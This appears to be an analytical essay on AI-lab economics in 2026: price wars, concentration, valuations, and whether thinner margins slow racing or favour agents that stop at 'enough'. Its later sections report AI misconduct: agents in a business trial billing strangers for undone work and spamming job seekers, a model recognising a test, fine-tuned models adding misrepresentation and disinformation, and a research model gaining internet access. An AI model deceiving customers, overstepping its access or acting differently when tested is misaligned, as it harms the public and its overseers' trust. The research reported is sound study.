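Anthropic's subscriptions included more usage than OpenAI's. Parekh describes tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a $200 monthly plan bought about five times as much use of Opus 5.5 as of GPT-6.1 Sol, valued at each company's list prices. Since Opus 5.5's list prices are double those of GPT-6.1 Sol, that is about 2.5 times as many tokens. Comparing only the per-token prices that businesses pay would therefore exaggerate how far Anthropic stayed out of the price war.

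### OpenAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu

The return to being best is the leader's profit minus the runner-up's. Anthropic's closest rival is OpenAI, and which of the two leads may change from month to month. OpenAI filed its own draft in June, but confidentially, so its accounts remain private. Anthropic's results therefore show that a leading laboratory could still earn money from its customers during a price war, but not how much more it earned than OpenAI.

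The comparison with lower-priced laboratories is easier, at least for revenue. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic took in about $184 million a day. It would need about 14 hours to match Zhipu's annual revenue of $106 million at the time its shares peaked. Even if Zhipu's revenue has grown tenfold since then, Anthropic would match a year of it in less than a week.

A laboratory can become one of the most used in the world and still earn very little. In the first week of June, Chinese models handled 14.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and American models handled 3.2 trillion, according to Global Times. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to use cheap models, but the gap between usage and revenue is far too large for that to explain all of it.

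DeepSeek has no listed shares and chose to compete on price. An unnamed industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity needed to produce the tokens. If that is accurate, customers were paying almost nothing toward the chips or the development of the next model. DeepSeek may accept this because its hedge-fund owner can cover the remaining costs, but a start-up that depends on selling access to its models could not charge so little for long.

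Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, gives Meta as an American example of a company that can release models without making money from them directly. In October, Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Its advertising business pays for both.

### Is the market still concentrated?

Du measures the concentration of the whole market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000.

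| Quarter | Index | Number of equal-sized firms that would give the same index |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Summer 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent over the three years, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent in 18 months. The four largest sellers still had 81 percent, down from about 95. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated", following the US competition authorities' pre-2023 guidelines. Under the current guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is highly concentrated.

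The index would probably be higher if it were calculated from revenue. DeepSeek's 13 percent appears to be a share of usage, given how little it charges. Suppose five laboratories each sell a fifth of all tokens, two of them at $2 per million and three at 25 cents. The index is 2,000 when calculated from tokens sold. But the two higher-priced laboratories each collect 42 percent of the revenue, which raises the index to about 3,630, more concentrated than a market split equally among three firms.

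Du's figures also end in March 2026, before the price war began. They show that competition had already increased, but not whether the price war reduced the leaders' share of the money.

### What investors expected

Share prices offer a different kind of evidence because they reflect expected future profits. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). PitchBook (2026) calculated that to justify this valuation, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, and PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's was about 44 percent in the second quarter.

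PitchBook also found that a gross margin below 35 percent would cut the company's fair value by 70 to 81 percent. The effect is so large because the company also has to pay for research, salaries and other costs out of its gross margin. If those costs take 30 percent of revenue, a gross margin of 44 percent leaves a profit of 14 percent of revenue, and a gross margin of 35 percent leaves 5 percent. The nine-point drop in gross margin therefore cuts profit by almost two thirds.

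Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it listed, according to MarketWatch. It sold shares at $83 on 19 November. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17 percent on the first day, taking the company's value to about $1.75 trillion. The offer price therefore valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

Suppose buyers wanted a return of 10 percent a year and expected the shares to trade at 25 times yearly profit at the end of 2030. By then the company would have to be worth about $2.2 trillion and earn about $88 billion a year. That profit would be 20 to 26 percent of sales on PitchBook's revenue range, which was for a lower valuation. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter, which leaves out some real costs, was about $10 billion at an annual rate.

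Investors paid $83 a share after seeing the third-quarter loss and the price cuts, so they evidently didn't expect competition to eliminate the leading laboratories' profits soon. But a share price is an average over possible futures, and the same $88 billion could come from a one-in-five chance of earning $440 billion a year. The valuation is compatible with either a few moderately profitable laboratories or a small chance of one enormous winner, so we can't infer from it how steeply profit rises as a laboratory's lead grows.

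### One winner, a few winners or none

OpenAI lost almost half of its market share between 2023 and 2026, and Anthropic overtook it in value. Within months, OpenAI won back some of Anthropic's coding customers. Capability and price can evidently move business between the leaders in either direction. In a winner-take-all market, the leader would instead pull further ahead and its rivals' sales would shrink.

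In the second quarter, Anthropic took in more than two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing. If there were no winners, prices would be close to running costs and nobody would earn a margin, which may be the case among firms that host the same open-weight models. Kharazian may be right that the price war is reducing the laboratories' ability to profit, but the margin shrank in the third quarter without disappearing.

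The evidence best fits a market with a few winners, and Hobart gives a reason it might stay that way. Industries dominated by one company tend to have strong network effects and need little capital. AI needs enormous amounts of capital, as does cloud computing, where three companies each have more than a tenth of the market. The high cost of entry limits the number of competitors, and the lack of network effects stops any one of them from taking the whole market.

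So far these winners have gained revenue more than profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on sales of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Kedrosky notes that in the first half it earned more in interest on its cash, $1.1 billion, than it lost on its operations. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026), who read the full 421-page filing, judged the company's position surprisingly good but thought the biggest open question was why revenue hadn't grown faster in the third quarter. He warns that if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation, Anthropic could struggle to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

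In a market with a few winners, moving from second place to first may bring in little extra profit, especially when the two leaders change places every few months. Falling out of the leading group is much worse, as the difference between Anthropic's revenue and Zhipu's suggests. Commoditization may therefore have narrowed the differences in reward among the leaders while leaving a large gap between them and the laboratories just behind.

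### Did the profit move to chips, clouds or applications?

Anthropic paid its suppliers about $9 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its sales, and made an operating loss of $693 million. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in April was about seven times Anthropic's in the quarter that ended in June.

The shortage of computing power lets the companies that rent out chips collect part of what customers pay for a good model. If the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter cost 25 percent more than the same capacity under a long contract, $1 billion of that would have been a premium for scarcity, which is more than Anthropic's operating loss.

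By November Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. The largest commitments Kahn and Rijo list are to Broadcom ($161 billion), SpaceX and Google ($121 billion each) and Amazon ($110 billion). Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of the total by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can't cancel some of these contracts, but its customers can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would hurt Anthropic before it hurt the suppliers.

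But a supplier's revenue isn't all profit either. Patience reports that CoreWeave, which borrows money to buy AI chips and rents them out, had a difficult October as interest rates rose. Hobart notes that shares in such companies fell because investors doubted that the companies would keep much of the money spent on AI. According to Zinner, some of Anthropic's suppliers are also among its shareholders and lenders, so they would share in its losses.

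Firms that build applications gained directly from the price war, since models are one of their largest costs. Lindy saved money by moving to DeepSeek, and Replit and DataCamp got discounts from OpenAI. Whether they keep the savings depends on their competitors. If every maker of email assistants can switch to the same cheap model, competition will push the price of the assistants down too, and the savings will go to their users.

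## Do thinner margins slow the race to build stronger models, or speed it up?

Anthropic lost part of its margin in the price war, yet by November it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. The fourth step of the hopeful argument implies the opposite, that a laboratory that earns less from a lead should put less effort into getting one. Economic theory mostly supports this for laboratories that have fallen behind. But it often predicts that thinner margins speed up laboratories that are level with each other, because a firm that earns almost nothing while tied has good reason to get ahead.

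A laboratory can move faster by spending more or by testing less. Commoditization may affect its spending and its caution differently.

### How a smaller advantage could make laboratories more careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that careful development hurts a company most when being first is worth a lot. A company that spends months on testing may lose customers, chips or researchers to a faster rival. If being first brings little advantage, the company loses little by the delay. Companies are then less likely to fall into a race to the bottom on safety, in which each one cuts its precautions because it expects the others to do so.

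They describe this as a problem of trust. A company that cares only about its own payoff should stay careful if:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the chance that a company's rival will also be careful, and a to d are the payoffs in the table, which are invented. In the right-hand column, a company gains less by cutting corners while its rival is careful, and loses less if it is careful while its rival cuts corners.

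| | Being first matters a lot | Being first matters less |
|---|---|---|
| a: both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| b: only the rival cuts corners | 0 | 1 |
| c: only this company cuts corners | 5 | 4 |
| d: both cut corners | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a careful rival needed to justify care | 67% | 33% |

With the payoffs in the left-hand column, a company should stay careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too, while with those in the right-hand column, one-third is enough. If commoditization changes payoffs in this way, companies that distrust each other are more likely to stay careful.

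But Askell and colleagues also warn that closely matched leaders make the problem worse, because a company can then take the lead by cutting only a few corners. They doubt that AI development has a finish line, and think companies may keep speeding up to stay ahead, especially when the gap is small. Commoditization shrinks the advantage of being first but also brings rivals closer together, so their analysis doesn't settle whether it slows the race or speeds it up.

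### Paying for training when margins are thin

Thin margins could also slow the race by leaving laboratories short of money. A company that sells tokens at little more than cost can't pay for a much larger training run from its sales. But investors have been funding the leaders. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and still had $131 billion. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, so at that rate its cash would cover almost 80 years of losses.

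The same cash would cover only about 15 percent of Anthropic's spending commitments. The company needs either fast-growing sales or more money from investors, who will provide it only if they expect large profits later. Thin margins could therefore slow a leading laboratory suddenly if investors stopped expecting those profits.

Fundraising has become part of the race. When Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO in June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that whichever of the two companies listed first would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent. A laboratory that depends on investors has to look like a winner to them, and the most obvious way to do that is to build a stronger model.

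Thin margins hurt laboratories with less money sooner. Zhipu lost about $38 billion of market value in two days after a rival overtook it, so each new share it sells would raise less money. If such companies drop out, fewer will compete to build stronger models, but the rest won't necessarily slow down.

Anthropic's contracts also make it hard for the company to slow down. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that some require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements. If Anthropic slowed down and lost sales because its models were out of date, it would still owe the minimum payments.

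### Why firms race to escape a tie

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) makes the best-known economic argument that competition speeds up research. A firm decides how much to spend on research by comparing its profit after an improvement with its profit without one. Competition can reduce both profits and still widen the gap between them, which gives the firm more incentive to do research. Economists call this the escape-competition effect.

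The table shows a made-up industry with two firms before and after a price war. Profits are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Profit when ahead | 10 | 8 |
| Profit when level | 5 | 1 |
| Profit when behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead of an equal | 5 | 7 |
| Gain from catching up with a leader | 5 | 1 |

No firm earns more after the price war than it did in the same position before. But a firm that is level with its rival now gains $7 billion by pulling ahead, up from $5 billion, so it has more reason to invest in research. A firm that is behind gains only $1 billion by catching up, because tied firms make little or no profit.

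The result depends on profit falling more for tied firms than for a leader. If the leader's profit had fallen to $4 billion instead of $8 billion, the gain from pulling ahead would have dropped from $5 billion to $3 billion, and the price war would have slowed both firms. A price war between equally good closed models mainly reduces the profit of tied firms. A strong open-weight model also limits what a leader can charge, so it reduces the reward for being ahead more than such a price war does.

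The price cuts of September 2026 encouraged laboratories to race because they lowered the prices of mid-tier models but not the flagships' input and output prices. A laboratory with only a mid-tier model therefore had more to gain from building a flagship, though only for the few weeks until cheaper models caught up.

### How fast copying changes the result

The overall pace also depends on how much of the time the firms are level. Aghion and colleagues model an industry in which two firms are either level or one step apart, and the leader has no reason to take another step until its rival catches up. Suppose a firm with $5 billion to gain takes five steps a decade on average, and one with $7 billion to gain takes seven.

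Before the price war, one of the two level firms pulls ahead after one year on average. The other then takes two years to catch up, so the best technology advances once every three years. After the price war, one firm pulls ahead in about nine months, but the discouraged follower takes ten years to catch up, so the best technology advances only once in almost 11 years. In this example, competition makes the level firms race harder but slows the industry down.

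If the follower can instead copy the leader in four months, however little it spends, the price war speeds up progress. The technology advances every 16 months before the price war and about every 12 and a half months afterward, because the firms are soon level again and racing to pull ahead. Progress is about a quarter faster, whereas the price war slowed it by almost three-quarters when copying was slow.

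Language models are closer to the case with fast copying. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in four months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. The comparison isn't exact, because followers must spend heavily on their own training, and distillation works less well for long agent tasks. Real leaders also keep improving their models while ahead, because their customers soon move on to newer ones.

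Aghion and colleagues predict that, across many industries, innovation rises with competition and then falls, forming an inverted U. Where competition is weak, firms are often technologically level, and more competition makes them innovate faster. Where competition is already fierce, most industries have one firm ahead and a discouraged follower, so more competition slows innovation. The researchers tested this with British firms' US patents, using thin profit margins as the sign of strong competition, and found the predicted curve. It was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close.

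No comparable estimate exists for AI laboratories, so we don't know which side of the peak they are on. The British study also covers many ordinary industries whose firms profited from the products they sold. Few of those firms could have funded years of spending with money from investors hoping for future returns, as AI laboratories have.

An earlier version of the paper also predicted that firms with more debt may innovate more, especially where competition is weaker. Anthropic's computing contracts create similar pressure, though not all of them are debt, because the company must keep earning enough to pay for them.

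### Why a bigger market may not bring more competitors

Cheaper tokens also make the market larger. John Sutton, who wrote the earlier paper on quality differences with Avner Shaked, argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when firms can win customers by spending more on quality, a larger market doesn't make room for more firms, each with less to gain from leading. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover once spent, such as the cost of a training run.

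If all the laboratories in a market together earn $10 billion a year before paying for training, and a competitive model costs $2 billion a year to develop, the market can support five laboratories. If earnings grow to $100 billion and the development cost stays the same, it can support 50. But a larger market also makes it worthwhile to spend more on a better model. If rivals raise their spending until a competitive model costs $20 billion a year, the market can still support only five laboratories, each spending ten times as much as before.

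Sutton compared food and drink industries across several countries. In industries such as salt, where advertising does little to make buyers prefer one brand, larger markets could support many more firms. In heavily advertised industries, a few firms could stay dominant no matter how large the market grew, because they kept spending more on their brands.

Thinner margins need not reduce spending on training if use grows enough to make up for lower prices. On OpenRouter, it was barely growing enough by November 2026. But spending would stop rising if buyers no longer noticed the difference between a good model and a slightly better one.

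Sutton's argument is strongest when a firm pays for quality before it sells anything, as laboratories do when they train a model. But reasoning models get part of their quality from using more computation on each question, and the laboratory pays for that computation with every sale. If laboratories increasingly improve their products this way, a larger market gives the biggest spender less of an advantage.

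### Closer rivals and smaller prizes in a model of the race

The economics so far concerns how hard laboratories try, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how much danger they accept. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so giving up 0.1 of safety helps a team as much as gaining 0.1 of capability.

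The winner's safety is also the chance that its project succeeds, so a winner with safety of 0.7 succeeds 70 percent of the time and causes a disaster 30 percent of the time. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The paper calls e "enmity", but it is how much less a team gets when a rival succeeds than when it succeeds itself. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1.

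When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses its safety level based on what the second team would do. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability, and each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, it succeeds 40 percent of the time, so letting it win is worth 0.2 to the second team. To win instead, the second team would have to choose a safety level below 0.2. It would then succeed just under 20 percent of the time, which is worth just under 0.2, so it has no reason to take the extra risk. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.4, the second team would gain by undercutting it.

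In general, up to a maximum of 1:

Leader's safety = lead / cost of losing

Commoditization can change both numbers on the right.

| | Lead | Cost of losing | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Closer rivals | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Smaller prize | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

The race becomes more dangerous as the leader's lead narrows, and less dangerous as the stakes of winning or losing shrink. If the lead and the stakes both halve, the danger stays the same. Commoditization therefore reduces the danger only if the stakes shrink proportionally faster than the lead.

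A smaller prize in dollars may not reduce the cost of losing. For a laboratory that cares only about profit and would earn nothing after a disaster, e is the fraction of the winner's profit that the runner-up fails to earn. In the earlier logit table, easier substitution cut the leader's profit from $2.36 to $0.79 per buyer and the follower's from $1.69 to $0.08. The leader's profit fell by two-thirds, but e rose from 0.28 to 0.90 because the follower's profit fell almost to zero.

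The result depends heavily on the laboratory's other motives. If its leaders valued avoiding the disaster at $10 on the same scale, e would be only about 0.05 before the change and 0.07 after it. People who expect a disaster to harm them too have much less reason to risk one, whatever happens to token prices.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. Suppose the penalty for losing is 0.5 and capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. If teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance is zero with two teams and 60 percent with five. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. Public leaderboards help buyers compare language models, but laboratories can also use them to see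 how close their rivals are.

The model has one race with one winner, whereas AI labs release new language models every few months and can lose customers after an accident. It also assumes that the first powerful AI will be transformative, so it fits a race to automate AI research better than ordinary competition to sell tokens.

### Openness and the time to be careful

A lead gives a laboratory time to spend on safety. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, warns that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. That would make it more likely that no laboratory could win while using a safety method that causes delay or limits performance. He views openness about safety measures and goals more favorably, because it can spread good practice.

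A laboratory that wants to spend four months testing a new model before releasing it can do so and still be first if its nearest rival is six months behind. If the gap is only three months, the laboratory has to skip some tests or give up the lead. In early December 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed one by about three months, and other closed laboratories were probably closer.

A laboratory with a six-month lead could use the time to test its model, but it may instead build a still stronger one, as Aghion's level firms would like to do. If the lead is worth very little, the laboratory may be willing to test for four months and come second. Bostrom's warning is therefore most serious when rivals are close but winning still matters a great deal.

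### Prizes beyond token sales

Price competition reduces what a laboratory earns from customers, but it has much less effect on what the laboratory can gain by using its best model itself. The most important of these internal uses may be building the next model.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It describes a possible future in which AI systems build and train their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement or "closing the loop". In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, closing the loop is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also says in the filing that Claude models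 increasingly perform its research, including its safety research.

Such a lead can grow without any sales. If a laboratory's private model makes its research 25 percent faster, the laboratory does in a year what takes a rival 15 months, so its lead grows by three months a year. A fall in token prices doesn't affect that gain. It can even make internal research more attractive, because the laboratory gives up less profit when it moves chips from serving customers to research. If a chip costs $3 an hour and brings in $6 from token sales, the laboratory gives up $3 of profit for each hour it uses the chip for research. If competition cuts that revenue to $3.50, the laboratory gives up only 50 cents.

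Cheap models also help trailing laboratories with their research. If every laboratory can buy a good coding agent, the leader's advantage may shrink, but all of them work faster, so commoditization could speed up the race.

Anthropic acknowledges some of the danger. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that in the amended filing, the company said it had previously failed to notice large increases in its research speed in time. It expected that it might soon reach the threshold for AI-driven progress in its own safety policy, though no existing model had done so. It also said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight. A share filing is partly an advertisement, as 凤凰网 notes, and a company seeking investors has reason to make its technology sound powerful. But investors can also sue over false statements in a filing.

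Governments want advanced AI for reasons that have little to do with selling tokens. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) describes growing talk of an AI race, sometimes in a military context, and links it to real changes in strategy, including China's stated goal of global leadership. A military that expects a better model to help it win a war won't lose interest because the price per token has fallen, and a close foreign rival may even increase its interest.

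Governments can also punish restraint. By Nolan's account, Anthropic rejected a condition that the US government could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic accepted a commercial loss to keep its limits, so laboratories don't always pursue every commercial opportunity. But the episode also shows that restraint can seriously hurt a laboratory even if its competitors aren't ahead of it.

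### What the laboratories did in 2026

If thin margins slowed the race, the price war should have made laboratories more willing to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders, both said they wanted to slow down, but on conditions. In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). In mid-September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported it. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that Anthropic won't carry out the plan alone, except for letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

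This is what Askell and colleagues would expect from companies that want everyone to be more careful but fear being the only one. It doesn't suggest that the price war had made a lead unimportant, because if Anthropic would lose little by being second, it could slow down without waiting for OpenAI.

About a week after Amodei's call, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol. Nolan and a colleague at Fortune point out that neither model was a major step up in capability, so the releases didn't directly contradict the plan. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated the model. By that account, price competition had not led Anthropic to test less.

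The price war may thus have moved some effort from making models stronger to making them cheaper. But cheaper models also help laboratories build stronger ones. In reinforcement learning, a model must produce a very large number of answers, so a laboratory that halves the cost of running its models can afford about twice as much of this training. Work on stronger models also continued. By early December Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which scored well above the flagship it had sold in September.

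OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company did this alone, during a price war and within weeks of launching its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The pause would have been very unlikely if competition made it impossible for any laboratory to stop, even briefly.

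The pause is weak evidence that thin margins caused the restraint, though. A security failure prompted it, and it lasted only 11 days, about an eighth as long as the best closed model's later lead over the best open one. OpenAI also kept competing for customers, releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the third day of the pause and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Because it had newly trained models ready to sell, it could stop training without immediately giving up revenue. A pause long enough to delay its next flagship would have been a much better test of how much OpenAI was willing to lose.

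## If laboratories' returns flattened, would buyers still want maximizing agents?

The fifth step of the hopeful argument is that agents that stop at "enough" can survive in the market. Their survival depends on how much the firms that use agents gain from better performance, not on what the laboratories earn. Commoditization may leave those gains as large as before, and it also makes tokens cheaper, so it is less expensive to have an agent try harder.

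### Tasks with a ceiling and contests

Some tasks, such as translating a document correctly or writing a program that passes all its tests, gain little or nothing from more work once they are done. In a contest, however, the reward depends only on rank. The first trader to reach an offer gets it, the highest bidder wins the auction, and the slightly more persuasive side may win a whole lawsuit. An advertisement that drew many customers last year may draw few this year if rivals' advertisements have improved.

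Some programmers see little benefit from a stronger model for much of their work. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), called Anthropic's Fable model incredible but thought that Opus, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and even GLM were good enough for most code. Fable's high price made him think about which work to give to which model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, likewise judged that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks.

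The same business often has both kinds of work. A law firm gains little from polishing a standard lease but a lot from a better argument in court. A task can also change from one kind to the other. Passing the tests may be enough for a company's internal payroll program, but if customers choose the fastest trading program, its developers must keep competing on speed after it passes every test. Lower profits at OpenAI or Anthropic don't change which kind of work a buyer has.

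### Capable models and maximizing agents

Whether an agent maximizes depends on the goal, tools and stopping rule its owner chooses, not only on how capable its model is. A very capable model told to fix a program until the tests pass can stop when they do, while a cheap model running in a loop that rewards every further gain may keep trying all night, even if its results are poor.

Even telling an agent to maximize doesn't reliably make it a maximizer. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model in Raschka's December comparison, came only 12th on a test in which agents try to make as much money as possible from a simulated vending machine. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It also recognized the test and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, so it might behave differently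 in a real business.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each got $300 in real money, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. Some pursued money recklessly. An agent running on the Qwen 3.8 model billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and one running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. None of the seven earned anything, and their model usage cost about $2,800.

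### How cheaper tokens change an agent's effort

Suppose a company asks an agent for a package design. Each attempt gets a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The company uses the best design, which is worth $100 times its score.

On average, the best of n attempts scores n/(n + 1), so the ninth attempt adds $1.11 to the expected value of the best design and the tenth adds 91 cents. A profit-maximizing agent that has to choose the number of attempts in advance makes 9 if each costs $1 and 31 if each costs 10 cents. A satisficing agent that stops at the first score of 0.9 or more has a one-in-ten chance of stopping on each attempt, so it makes 10 attempts on average at either price.

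The comparison slightly favors the satisficing agent, because only that agent checks each score before deciding whether to continue. A maximizer that also checks would stop once a score reaches about 0.86 if attempts cost $1, or about 0.96 if they cost 10 cents.

| Agent | Attempts at $1 | Average profit | Attempts at $0.10 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer, number chosen in advance | 9 | $81.00 | 31 | $93.78 |
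| Maximizer, decides after each score | 7 | $85.86 | 22 | $95.53 |
| Satisficing agent, stops at 0.9 | 10 | $85.00 | 10 | $94.00 |

Both maximizers roughly triple their effort when tokens become cheaper. At $1, the three agents work about equally hard, but at 10 cents the maximizers make two to three times as many attempts as the satisficing agent. The maximizers have no score that counts as good enough, so they stop only when the next attempt would cost more than it is likely to add. They would never stop if attempts were free.

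However, the satisficing agent earns its owner only 86 cents less than the best maximizer at the high price and $1.53 less at the low one, under 2 percent of the profit in both cases. This supports the hopeful argument for work where a better result is worth only proportionally more. Where a task has a true ceiling, the owner loses no profit if the agent stops there.

The result is different in a contest. Suppose two companies now compete for a $100 contract, and the one with the better design gets all of it. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the attempts. If both use maximizing agents, each makes 25 attempts when an attempt costs $1 and 250 when it costs 10 cents. Either way, each company spends $25, wins half the time and makes an average profit of $25. Neither gains from the tenfold price cut, because both spend all the savings on more attempts.

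If one company instead uses the agent that stops at 0.9, its rival can plan around that limit.

| | Attempts cost $1 | Attempts cost $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's attempts | 27 | 99 |
| Satisficing agent's chance of winning | 34% | 10% |
| Its owner's average profit | $24 | $9 |
| Owner's average profit if both maximize | $25 | $25 |

The limit costs its owner about $1 when tokens are expensive and $16 when they are cheap. The owner could raise the threshold to 0.99, but the rival would adjust too, and a threshold that rises whenever a rival tries harder does little to limit the agent. So in contests, cheap tokens make step 5 harder to satisfy, even if the laboratory that sells them makes no profit.

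### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

The maximizer in the package example only makes more attempts, but a real agent may also change its methods, for instance by making false claims. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience leads to such changes.

Two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of these simulated people preferred. A second method also taught it to predict what they would say about both versions.

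El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the results of the second method. A trained model no better than its original would win 50 percent of the choices.

| Task and model | Choices won against the original | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
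| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Dishonesty increased in five of the six rows, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the reported figure was 78. But most of the increases are small in absolute terms; Llama, for example, misrepresented about three more products in every thousand.

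The advantage also held with human readers, at least for sales. They preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

However, the models may not have won those choices by being dishonest. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won hardly any more often, while Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more often. Llama's sales pitches did slightly better with the first training method than with the second, winning 56.3 percent of choices, and misrepresentation rose only to 2.41 percent. The paper's abstract pairs that larger sales gain with the second method's 14 percent relative increase in misrepresentation, but the first method's relative increase was only 5.7 percent.

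The experiment shows that a reward for beating a competitor can make a model less honest even if nobody asks it to lie. El and Zou didn't compare these models with ones trained only to reach a fixed standard, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a standard would have prevented this. The simulated customers also couldn't return a product, warn others or sue. El and Zou note that in real markets the public usually suffers the harm from such deception, and companies pay only if a court holds them liable.

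### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has a longer contest called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. Over a simulated year, it finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its instructions say that it will be judged "solely" on its final bank balance, so a higher balance is always better. In another version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

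Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the results and conduct of leading models in September. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented one.

| Model | Average final balance, alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
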